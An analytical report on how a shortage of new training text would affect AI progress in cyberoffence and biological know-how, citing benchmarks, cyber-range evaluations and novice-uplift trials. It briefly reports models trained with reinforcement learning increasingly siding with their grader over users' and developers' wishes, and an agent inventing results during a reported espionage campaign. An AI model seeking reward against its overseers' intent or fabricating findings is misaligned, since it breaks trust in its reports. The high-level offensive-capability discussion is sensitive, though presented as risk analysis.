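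DePue argues that this spending explains why laboratories now excel at different things. In his account, OpenAI leads in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity because each set out to collect data and build environments for that field. He also thinks models would be as good at accounting and many legal and medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for them.

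The first claim is plausible, but DePue offers no measurements for it. A company that wants to lead in a field also hires specialists and uses more compute on it, which makes the effect of data hard to isolate. Anthropic's strength may also come from spillover from its long concentration on programming, since Moonshot's models got better at hacking without anyone setting out to teach them.

If DePue is even partly right, the practice developers buy will increasingly determine which skills improve. Purchased practice is more selective than the web data that every laboratory used to train on, which improved many skills together whether or not anyone had chosen them. Customers pay for models that write and secure software, so practice relevant to hacking has a large commercial market. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is expanding its work in biology as well. Some tasks that train a model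 to help with drug research could also teach skills useful for making a pathogen, even though no legitimate customer wants a model that can do that. An advertiser could also pay for a model that is rewarded in training for changing people's attitudes.

More varied practice may also affect what models tend to do, as distinct from what they can do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework which predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours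 strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a text shortage pushed developers towards more practice, it could therefore make models less trustworthy without making them more capable.

### The argument that some dangerous skills would slow less

The main argument that a data shortage would slow some dangerous skills less than general capability relies on models learning through practice. The argument has four steps.

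1. When new text runs out, developers put more effort into practice on checkable tasks.
2. Practice keeps improving the skills it covers without new text.
3. Software can check some dangerous skills, notably hacking, more easily than the average general skill.
4. So a shortage slows those dangerous skills less than it slows general capability.

The first premise fits what happened in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI made little progress in pretraining and greatly increased its reinforcement learning. A shortage would free up compute and researchers more than money, because most of the text cost nothing. But a developer could also use them to train larger models on the old text or to generate synthetic text. And the shift to practice counts as an effect of the shortage only if a laboratory with enough text wouldn't have made it anyway.

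If only web text runs out, developers can pay experts to write more tasks. The cut-off laboratory in the original comparison gets no new writing from paid experts either, so it would have to rely on self-play and on tasks extracted automatically from existing software. That would favour programming and hacking even more strongly over fields such as medicine, where experts write many of the tasks.

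The second premise is partly true. Models can usefully train on the same task many more times than on the same text, and they can write new tasks. But as models improve, their tasks become too easy to teach them much. Gains from a fixed set of tasks level off, and practice works better when pretraining was better. DePue thinks developers are already running out of hard tasks.

The model with invented numbers shows how the first two premises interact. The table gives the cut-off laboratory's delay in reaching a threshold that the supplied laboratory reaches in 12 months. In the middle column, the cut-off laboratory increases its practice by half in response to the shortage. In the last column, it also loses a fifth of the benefit of practice because its pretraining has stopped improving. None of the columns includes repeated or synthetic text.

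| Skill | Same practice as before | Half as much practice again | Same, minus a fifth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberoffence | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Biological know-how | 108 months | 68 months | 88 months |
| Broad benchmark average | 28 months | 15 months | 21 months |

Extra practice shortens every delay, and the data shortage still delays cyberoffence the least. If the laboratory doubled its practice and lost none of the benefit, cyberoffence would not be delayed at all, while most other skills would still fall behind.

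The third premise is the weakest, because it depends on what "general" means. Hacking is easier to check than legal advice or historical writing, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. But the Epoch Capabilities Index leans towards mathematics and programming, which are just as easy to check. If the broad average depended on practice as much as cyberoffence does, with a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the two would have identical delays in every column. The argument that hacking would slow less is therefore much stronger when the comparison is with a model's breadth of knowledge than when it is with the index.

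The premise also applies to only some dangerous skills. Software can check parts of many long tasks, but it can't check whether a laboratory procedure works or whether an argument has changed someone's mind. A shift towards practice on checkable tasks could slow progress on those skills further, since it would draw compute and staff away from them.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a model practises the dangerous skill or something close to it. Developers could leave hacking out of training, as Moonshot did when it removed security exercises. Moonshot's model still kept most of its improvement in hacking, which suggests that ordinary programming practice may be close enough.

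## Cyberoffence

Programming practice probably teaches some parts of hacking better than others. An attacker first finds a flaw, which is a mistake in software such as a failure to limit how much input a program accepts. The attacker then builds an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something useful, such as read another user's files. An intrusion, or break-in to a whole network, takes many such steps. Models learn these skills from different data, so a text shortage is unlikely to slow them equally.

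### Finding flaws

Software makers have published known flaws for decades in a standard catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). For open-source programs, anyone can also compare the code before and after the repair. CyberGym, a benchmark built from 1,507 past flaws, uses both versions to test whether a model can reproduce a flaw that someone has already described. The model has to find an input that crashes the original program but not the repaired one, and software checks the result. For discovering flaws in source code, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found no benchmark that still had room for higher scores.

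Software can confirm a flaw that a model has found, but not that a program has none left. Training a model to label code as safe or flawed is even harder. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) warns that most existing labels are unreliable, partly because a function that looks dangerous may be harmless in context.

The best evidence on finding software flaws comes from companies that used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the companies may have searched much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in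 curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, after its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms. Part of the reason is that it can often check whether a suspected flaw is real by building an exploit for it.

Models probably learn most of the skill of finding vulnerabilities from ordinary programming, since looking for mistakes in unfamiliar code is a large part of a programmer's job. A laboratory cut off from new text would no longer get new CVE entries written by others, but its own models could keep finding and confirming flaws in public software, which would produce a growing supply of security data without human writers.

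### Building exploits

Working exploits against well-protected software are published much less often than descriptions of flaws. An AI developer can still use the flaws as exercises, because the model only needs a flawed version of the program to attack. Epoch AI lists several tests made this way. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Linux operating system and ordinary programs, and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench has 405 financial programs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

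Exploits are the easiest part of hacking to check. In ExploitGym, a model succeeds if it can read a secret string that only a full exploit would reach. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards up to 16 points for each. A model earns some points for partial control and all 16 for being able to run any code on the target. Partial credit would also help in training, because a model could learn from its better attempts at tasks it never fully solves.

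The checks have some gaps. A model may get in through a different flaw from the intended one, so ExploitGym uses a second language model to judge which flaw the first one used. ExploitGym also estimates that a full exploit is possible for only 60–70% of its flaws. A developer who trained on the whole set would waste computing power on tasks that no model could solve.

New security text is useful to an attacker even if the attacker's model never trained on it. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model could read about each flaw as it worked, so a laboratory with an ageing training set could still build a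 model that exploits new flaws.

### Running an intrusion

Detailed records of real intrusions are scarce, and Zhuo and colleagues point out that publishing complex attacks on real systems can raise ethical issues. AI companies do have private records of attacks that criminals and spies carried out with the companies' models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic spent a year investigating such cases and sorted them by the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public database.

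Developers can instead train and test models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a planned route for the attacker. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take an expert around 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

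Software can easily count completed steps, but the count doesn't show whether a model avoided detection, which matters in a real attack. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that practised only on such ranges would have no reason to learn stealth. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found the attacks of current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI is now building ranges with active defences, so this gap may narrow, but ranges remain few. AISI has two and OpenAI has 15 of its own, compared with thousands of known software flaws.

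Programming contributes less here, because a model must also follow a plan over many hours. When a model stalls partway through a cyber range, AISI often can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of the plan.

An attacker doesn't need rare techniques against a badly protected network. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial Claude coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, mostly with unsophisticated open-source tools. Only a few intrusions succeeded. The agent sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its findings by hand, and secret attack data would probably not have fixed that weakness.

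### How fast hacking skill is growing

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI measures progress with an 80% time horizon, the time an expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months.

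Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. Growing from 16 minutes to eight hours requires 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more only about six months after Sonnet 4.5's release. This overstates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time, and six tasks are too few to establish a horizon. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and without a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

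Peters (2025) began an independent series of estimates by applying the same idea to five benchmarks. That work led to Lyptus Research, Peters' non-profit group in Australia, which tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder reports the group's results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
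|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The doubling times are easier to compare than the horizons themselves. Peters estimated a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, and Lyptus Research estimated about three hours for those of early 2026. That is five doublings in roughly eight months, far faster than either trend, so most of the difference probably comes from the change in method. The horizon also depends on the token limit. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

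These trends are too imprecise to reveal a moderate data shortage. If a shortage cut the growth rate by 40%, the doubling time would lengthen from 4.7 to 7.8 months, a change about as large as AISI's revision between November and February. AISI fitted its trend to only a few models, although leaving out any one of them kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete grew quickly from late 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling slowly and the company was building one reasoning model after another on the same pretrained model. At OpenAI at least, gains in hacking skill during that period can't have depended much on new pretraining text. They may still have depended on security tasks that experts wrote for post-training.

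Epoch AI's cyber index, the Cyber-ECI, combines benchmarks that mostly measure exploit building. The June 2026 version put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. These intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain. Some early comparisons found the two models equal because they used an older version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

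### Whether hacking is a by-product of programming

If hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, a text shortage should slow it only as much as it slows programming and reasoning. Zhuo and colleagues take this view, arguing that many attacks depend on reasoning about a system and writing code for it, and that deleting examples of exploits from the training data leaves both abilities intact. AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks is also close to the one for software tasks in general. *Citizen Hacker*'s *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* reports that Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to better general reasoning rather than specialised training. This claim is second-hand, and a company has some reason to describe a dangerous skill as unintended.

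Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, is a good test of the by-product explanation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British-American study, reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 finished one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

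Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3* compares the same models on other skills. DeepSWE tests software engineering, and HLE is a set of very hard academic questions, which the models could use tools to answer. GLM-5.2 is Z.ai's previous model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
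| HLE (academic questions) | 54.7 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| CyberGym (reproducing flaws) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Kimi K3 nearly matched the US models at software engineering (DeepSWE) and at reproducing known flaws (CyberGym), but had less than half their score at building exploits (ExploitBench). A ceiling might explain the close scores on CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers essentially saturated, but not those on DeepSWE, where every model had plenty of room to improve. GLM-5.3 was no better than Kimi K3 at software engineering, yet scored 22 points more on ExploitBench. So the ability to reproduce known flaws seems to come with programming skill, while building exploits seems to require something more.

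The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 lacked data. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, which here means training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so copied outputs would include a lot of programming and very little exploit building. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 is an example of how a gap in domain data can hold back one skill while related skills improve. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had given Kimi K3 less practice on security tasks than its rivals gave their models.

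GLM-5.3 helps to separate the effect of training text from that of practice, because Z.ai built it on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Because scores on different benchmarks started at different levels, we compare gains in the odds, which are the score divided by the points remaining to 100. The odds rose 3.7-fold on ExploitBench, 2.4-fold on DeepSWE, 1.6-fold on CyberGym and 1.4-fold on the academic questions. Exploit building thus improved the most of the four and academic knowledge the least, as we would expect if practice matters more for hacking than for knowledge.

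Z.ai calls the hacking gains "emergent" and says they came faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says Chinese laboratories fine-tune their open models to improve at cyber tasks, so some of the gain may have been deliberate. Z.ai also hasn't shown how much of its post-training material was written by people, and a laboratory without new human data might not have been able to repeat the result.

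### What the lag of open models shows

Open-weight models seem to trail further in hacking than in general ability, which would also count against the by-product explanation. Epoch AI puts the lag at 6–7 months on its cyber index and four months on its general one. But the cyber figure is from October 2026 and covers only GLM-5.3. The general figure is an average over models from early 2026, and Epoch AI published it in May, before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 existed.

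Other comparisons give different answers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a US model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. It therefore lagged by six months overall and four in hacking, whereas Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than overall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the same model trailed by four months on short hacking tasks and by nearly seven on cyber ranges. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on its general index since 2023, and the leading open models are now Chinese.

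The lags therefore don't establish that hacking ability and general ability have diverged. The Kimi K3 comparison is stronger evidence because it uses the same models on every test, but ExploitBench covers flaws in only one program. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so customers would see a smaller difference than the testers did.

### The case that data limit the field

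There are three reasons to think that hacking depends on scarce data. First, the most valuable material is secret. NCC Group, a security consultancy, writes that "Defensive information is shared, but cutting-edge attack tools and techniques are not." Second, models get little experience of specialist tools. Zhuo and colleagues observe that AI agents tend to use ordinary commands and search tools, and have a limited understanding of programs made for security work. Third, attack methods change, so even a good archive goes out of date.

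In its forecast of the threat up to 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre judged that sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to be limited to attackers with good training data, among other resources. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign was state-sponsored, as the forecast implied, but it didn't need its own training data because it could use a model that Anthropic had already trained. A shortage of attack data limits whoever trains the model, but one developer with enough data can pass the resulting skill on to many users.

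The clearest sign of a data limit is the sharp drop in performance at reverse engineering that the centre reported in March 2026. Models were improving quickly, though. No public model could complete the centre's simulated attack at the time, but Mythos Preview completed a comparable one on AISI's range in April.

Reverse engineering is also easier to practise than one would expect from how little is written about it. The model has to work without a program's original code, but for open-source programs that code can be used to check its answers. AISI's short tasks include reverse engineering, and Mythos Preview completes all six of the longest tasks in that collection. AISI doesn't publish a separate trend for reverse engineering, so models may still be weaker at it than at other tasks.

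The supply of exercises is large enough to weaken the argument from secrecy somewhat. CyberGym, ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench together contain 2,810 real flaws, though some may overlap. If exercises built from other past flaws can be reused about 25 times each, as Tan and colleagues found for mathematics problems, a few thousand would provide a lot of practice. Still, 2,810 is far fewer than the 21,336 programming tasks that one public project extracted automatically from open-source software. Many old flaws will also become too easy to teach models anything as the models improve.

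Training on security material has produced gains of very different sizes. In the *Feyospace-v1* experiments, adding examples of exploits raised one open model's score by only six points, while GLM-5.3's much broader post-training more than doubled its ExploitBench score. Zhuo and colleagues also cite two studies in which synthetic records of long hacking sessions improved models on several sets of practice challenges. The best CyberGym score listed in their February 2026 survey was 28.9%. Six months later GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, so any data limits did not prevent very fast progress.

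### How far a shortage would slow each part

A text shortage would probably slow exploit building least, because software can check whether an exploit works and models can practise on thousands of past flaws. GLM-5.3 also made large gains without new pretraining. The earlier invented figures included a 50% cut in cyberoffence progress from a shortage. That now looks too high for exploits, at least in the first year or two. After that, models may have mastered most of the old flaws, and a developer would need harder ones.

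Progress in finding software flaws would probably slow about as much as progress in programming. A model needs broad knowledge of code, which existing training data supplies, and it can confirm many of the flaws it finds. The slowdown would be greatest for new programming languages and types of software, because existing data contains few examples of their common flaws.

The effect on intrusion is the hardest to judge. A shortage of web text alone might hardly matter, since few real attacks appear there. A shortage that also stopped experts from writing tasks would matter more, because experts have to design cyber ranges and decide what a realistic defender would do. Progress would then depend on whether developers could generate varied networks automatically and how well planning skills from other long tasks carried over to intrusion.

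If the next level that worries a government requires tasks eight times as long as today's, reaching it would take three doublings, or about 14 months at AISI's February rate. A 10% cut in the growth rate would delay that level by under two months, a 30% cut by six months and a 50% cut by 14 months. Delays near the low end seem more likely for exploits, while delays near the high end are possible for intrusions if expert help also runs out.

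A data shortage can no longer delay the arrival of AI that can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can do this once it has access to them, and Mythos Preview could do so three months earlier. A shortage could still delay models that can defeat an alert security team, a skill for which developers have the fewest records and the least realistic practice.

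## Biological know-how

AI models can practice biology much less easily than hacking, because a laboratory result can take days. They therefore depend more on records that people made. The effect of a text shortage would depend on which part of biology a model is learning, because the data for each part come from different sources.

Published knowledge is what papers, textbooks and databases contain. Troubleshooting judgement is the ability to work out why an experiment failed and what to try next. Hands-on skill is physical technique, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Biological design means using specialised models to propose new proteins or other molecules. Most of these models learn from biological data instead of text.

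| Part | Where the data are | How to check an answer | Time a check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | papers, textbooks, databases | compare it with a source | seconds |
| Troubleshooting judgement | private notebooks, experts' memories | ask an expert or repeat the experiment | under an hour for an expert, days or weeks for an experiment |
| Hands-on skill | videos, supervised practice | examine what the person made | days or weeks |
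| Biological design | sequence databases, laboratory measurements | predict with software, then make and measure the molecule | seconds to predict, days or weeks to measure |

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes several kinds: expert judgement that people could write down but rarely do, muscle memory, and knowledge that exists only across a team whose members each know a part. Of these, only expert judgement could easily become training text.

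Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that inexperience protects against misuse less than people think, because basic skills are fairly easy to acquire. The judgement that takes people longest to learn is also the least written about, which is a problem for AI developers.

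### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without the filters that normally block hazardous biology requests.

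Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks resembled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and even the list of available materials included things they didn't need.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

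Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

Partial progress is more informative, because more people achieved it. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave a modest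 benefit, though they may have given none, and a very large benefit looks unlikely.

METR (2026), an AI-testing organisation that helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. It puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Researchers can run a software benchmark on a new model within a day of its release, but a trial like this can finish after developers have replaced the models it tested.

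### A study at the computer

A second study of beginners used many of the same models and found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did a single task, either with models or without them.

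Beginners with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet, so they were roughly three and a half times as accurate. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups by the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

One problem set was the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. It has 322 questions, some with images, about practical work in virology labs, with a focus on troubleshooting. Beginners scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without them. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not AI, scored 0.222. On a test about human pathogens, beginners scored 0.413 with models and 0.104 without.

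The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, almost twice the 0.253 that beginners scored with help from several models. Some participants evidently had a right answer available and didn't use it.

Access to models did not help participants on a long virology problem, where they scored 0.534 on average with models and 0.582 without. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the problem was based on. This fits the filtering experiments on text models, where giving a model the facts largely made up for leaving them out of its training data. The evidence is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

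Older models had shown little effect even on work done at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit that could have been due to chance. It also cites a RAND exercise in which access to a language model made no significant difference to teams' plans. The tasks differed between studies, but the models' value as advisers probably grew a lot between 2023 and 2025.

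### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it appears from the headlines. If the starting accuracy is 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) means people were between 2.4 and 5.3 times as accurate with AI. The range for the pooled laboratory estimate goes up to 2.62, so the two ranges just overlap. The laboratory tasks also left less room for a large ratio. When 55% of people can grow cells without AI, even a perfect adviser could multiply the success rate by only 1.8.

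A physical procedure also makes a benefit harder to detect, because one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 75% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. If a model raises the success rate at each step to 78%, the chance of finishing rises to 8.3%. That would be a real improvement, but a trial with about 75 people in each group would usually miss it. (These numbers are invented.)

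A model's answer can be the finished work in a computer task, but in a laboratory someone has to carry it out by hand, and text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may also have asked the wrong questions. Experts wrote most of the biology benchmarks in precise technical language, whereas a beginner with a cloudy dish may not know which details matter. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

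Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, use the trial's transcripts and notebooks to challenge the conclusion many researchers drew from it, that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. They looked at a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list before assembling them.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because they had asked for the right pieces, though many had also asked for several others. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces people used in their last attempt, and found that 27 used the wrong ones and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 people left who could have succeeded, 12 did, a success rate of 41% at the hands-on part, compared with 21% under the original count.

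So about half of these participants had gone wrong before their manual skill could matter, often after following bad advice from a model. The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, because people who chose correctly were probably more capable to begin with. Still, this reanalysis changes what the trial implies about later models, because better advice could have prevented many of the failures without any improvement in anyone's technique.

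Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. A new trial could therefore plausibly find a larger benefit, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR proposes running one every six months. The closest evidence on newer models comes from experts working at computers. In a study that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available points with the company's models and 37% with the internet alone.

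In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters said they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future version of the wet lab trial found a fivefold benefit from LLMs.

### What a halt in new text would change

A data shortage would come too late to delay much of the danger from models learning published biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for experts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored about three points less. If a government had set its threshold at expert performance on this test, models would have crossed it in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists who answered questions in their own specialities.

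GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests. One of them, World-Class Biology, covers highly specialised knowledge. In an earlier SecureBio assessment, another new OpenAI model also failed to beat its predecessors on that test. One would expect this pattern if practice improves a model's reasoning about experiments while the model still has to learn rare facts by reading. But OpenAI may have put less effort into specialised biology, and two disappointing results are weak evidence of a trend.

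Models have presumably been trained on most of the relevant public literature already. A halt in its growth would leave that material in the training data, whereas the filtering experiments removed it. Models would mainly miss recent discoveries, which matter more to someone trying to do something new than to someone following an old method.

Troubleshooting is different, because scientists never published much of what a model would need to learn it. A paper usually reports the version of an experiment that worked. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, notes that real laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from the figures in papers may miss. Training data built from those papers would have the same gap, and another ten years of similar papers wouldn't fill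 it.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested how well models handle such unpublished material. They built 20 tasks from the private records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. In each task, a model received everything the laboratory knew at a given point and had to choose the next step. The researchers compared its choice with the laboratory's own, using about 20 yes-or-no criteria per task.

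The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, and 45% of the criteria were met by none of the five models. The models identified what a measurement was in 47% of cases, but met only 21% of the criteria that required choosing or ranking. No model met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

These failures don't seem to come from a lack of facts. The researchers picked five important decisions that every model had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. It made all five decisions correctly. One hint, for example, was to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. The hints contained no new biology, so the model must have had the knowledge it needed but failed to apply it.

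This weakens the case that biology depends heavily on domain text. If models already have the knowledge, they may need practice at making decisions, and more general practice in reasoning might help too. However, Reilly and colleagues ran each hinted task only once, and a hint of that kind supplies much of the reasoning. The laboratory's own choice may not have been the only sensible one. Reilly and colleagues' company, Gamow Labs, also sells this kind of data, so it benefits if developers conclude that models need more of it.

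Some evidence suggests that training in one area of biology doesn't fully carry over to another. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for the life sciences but did not specifically train it on virology. It matched or beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every listed biology and chemistry test except virology troubleshooting. If practice elsewhere in biology transferred completely, its virology performance should have improved too. This single exception could be chance, but it is consistent with the weak transfer to medicine in the earlier studies of practice.

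### Where new laboratory data could come from

Developers can buy troubleshooting data from experts. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $400,000 to make, or around $1,200 per question. At that price, 21,336 questions, the number of programming tasks that one project extracted automatically, would cost about $26 million. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but finding enough experienced virologists to write the questions would be harder.

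Old laboratory notebooks are probably a better source than newly written questions, because they record what people tried and what happened. A developer could turn each recorded decision into a task, as Gamow Labs did, without running new experiments. But the records are private, and someone has to judge which decisions were good. Reilly and colleagues had biologists verify every task.

Unpublished results also make good tests, because a model can't have read the answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI obtained 21 private results from seven academics, which are enough for an exploratory test but far too few for training.

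Video could teach some of the technique that text leaves out, as the popularity of YouTube in the laboratory trial suggests. A model might learn from video what healthy cells look like, or spot a mistake through a user's camera. But a recording doesn't convey how much force someone used, and instructional videos mostly show successful work. Even a model that had learned everything video can teach would need a person or a robot to do the work.

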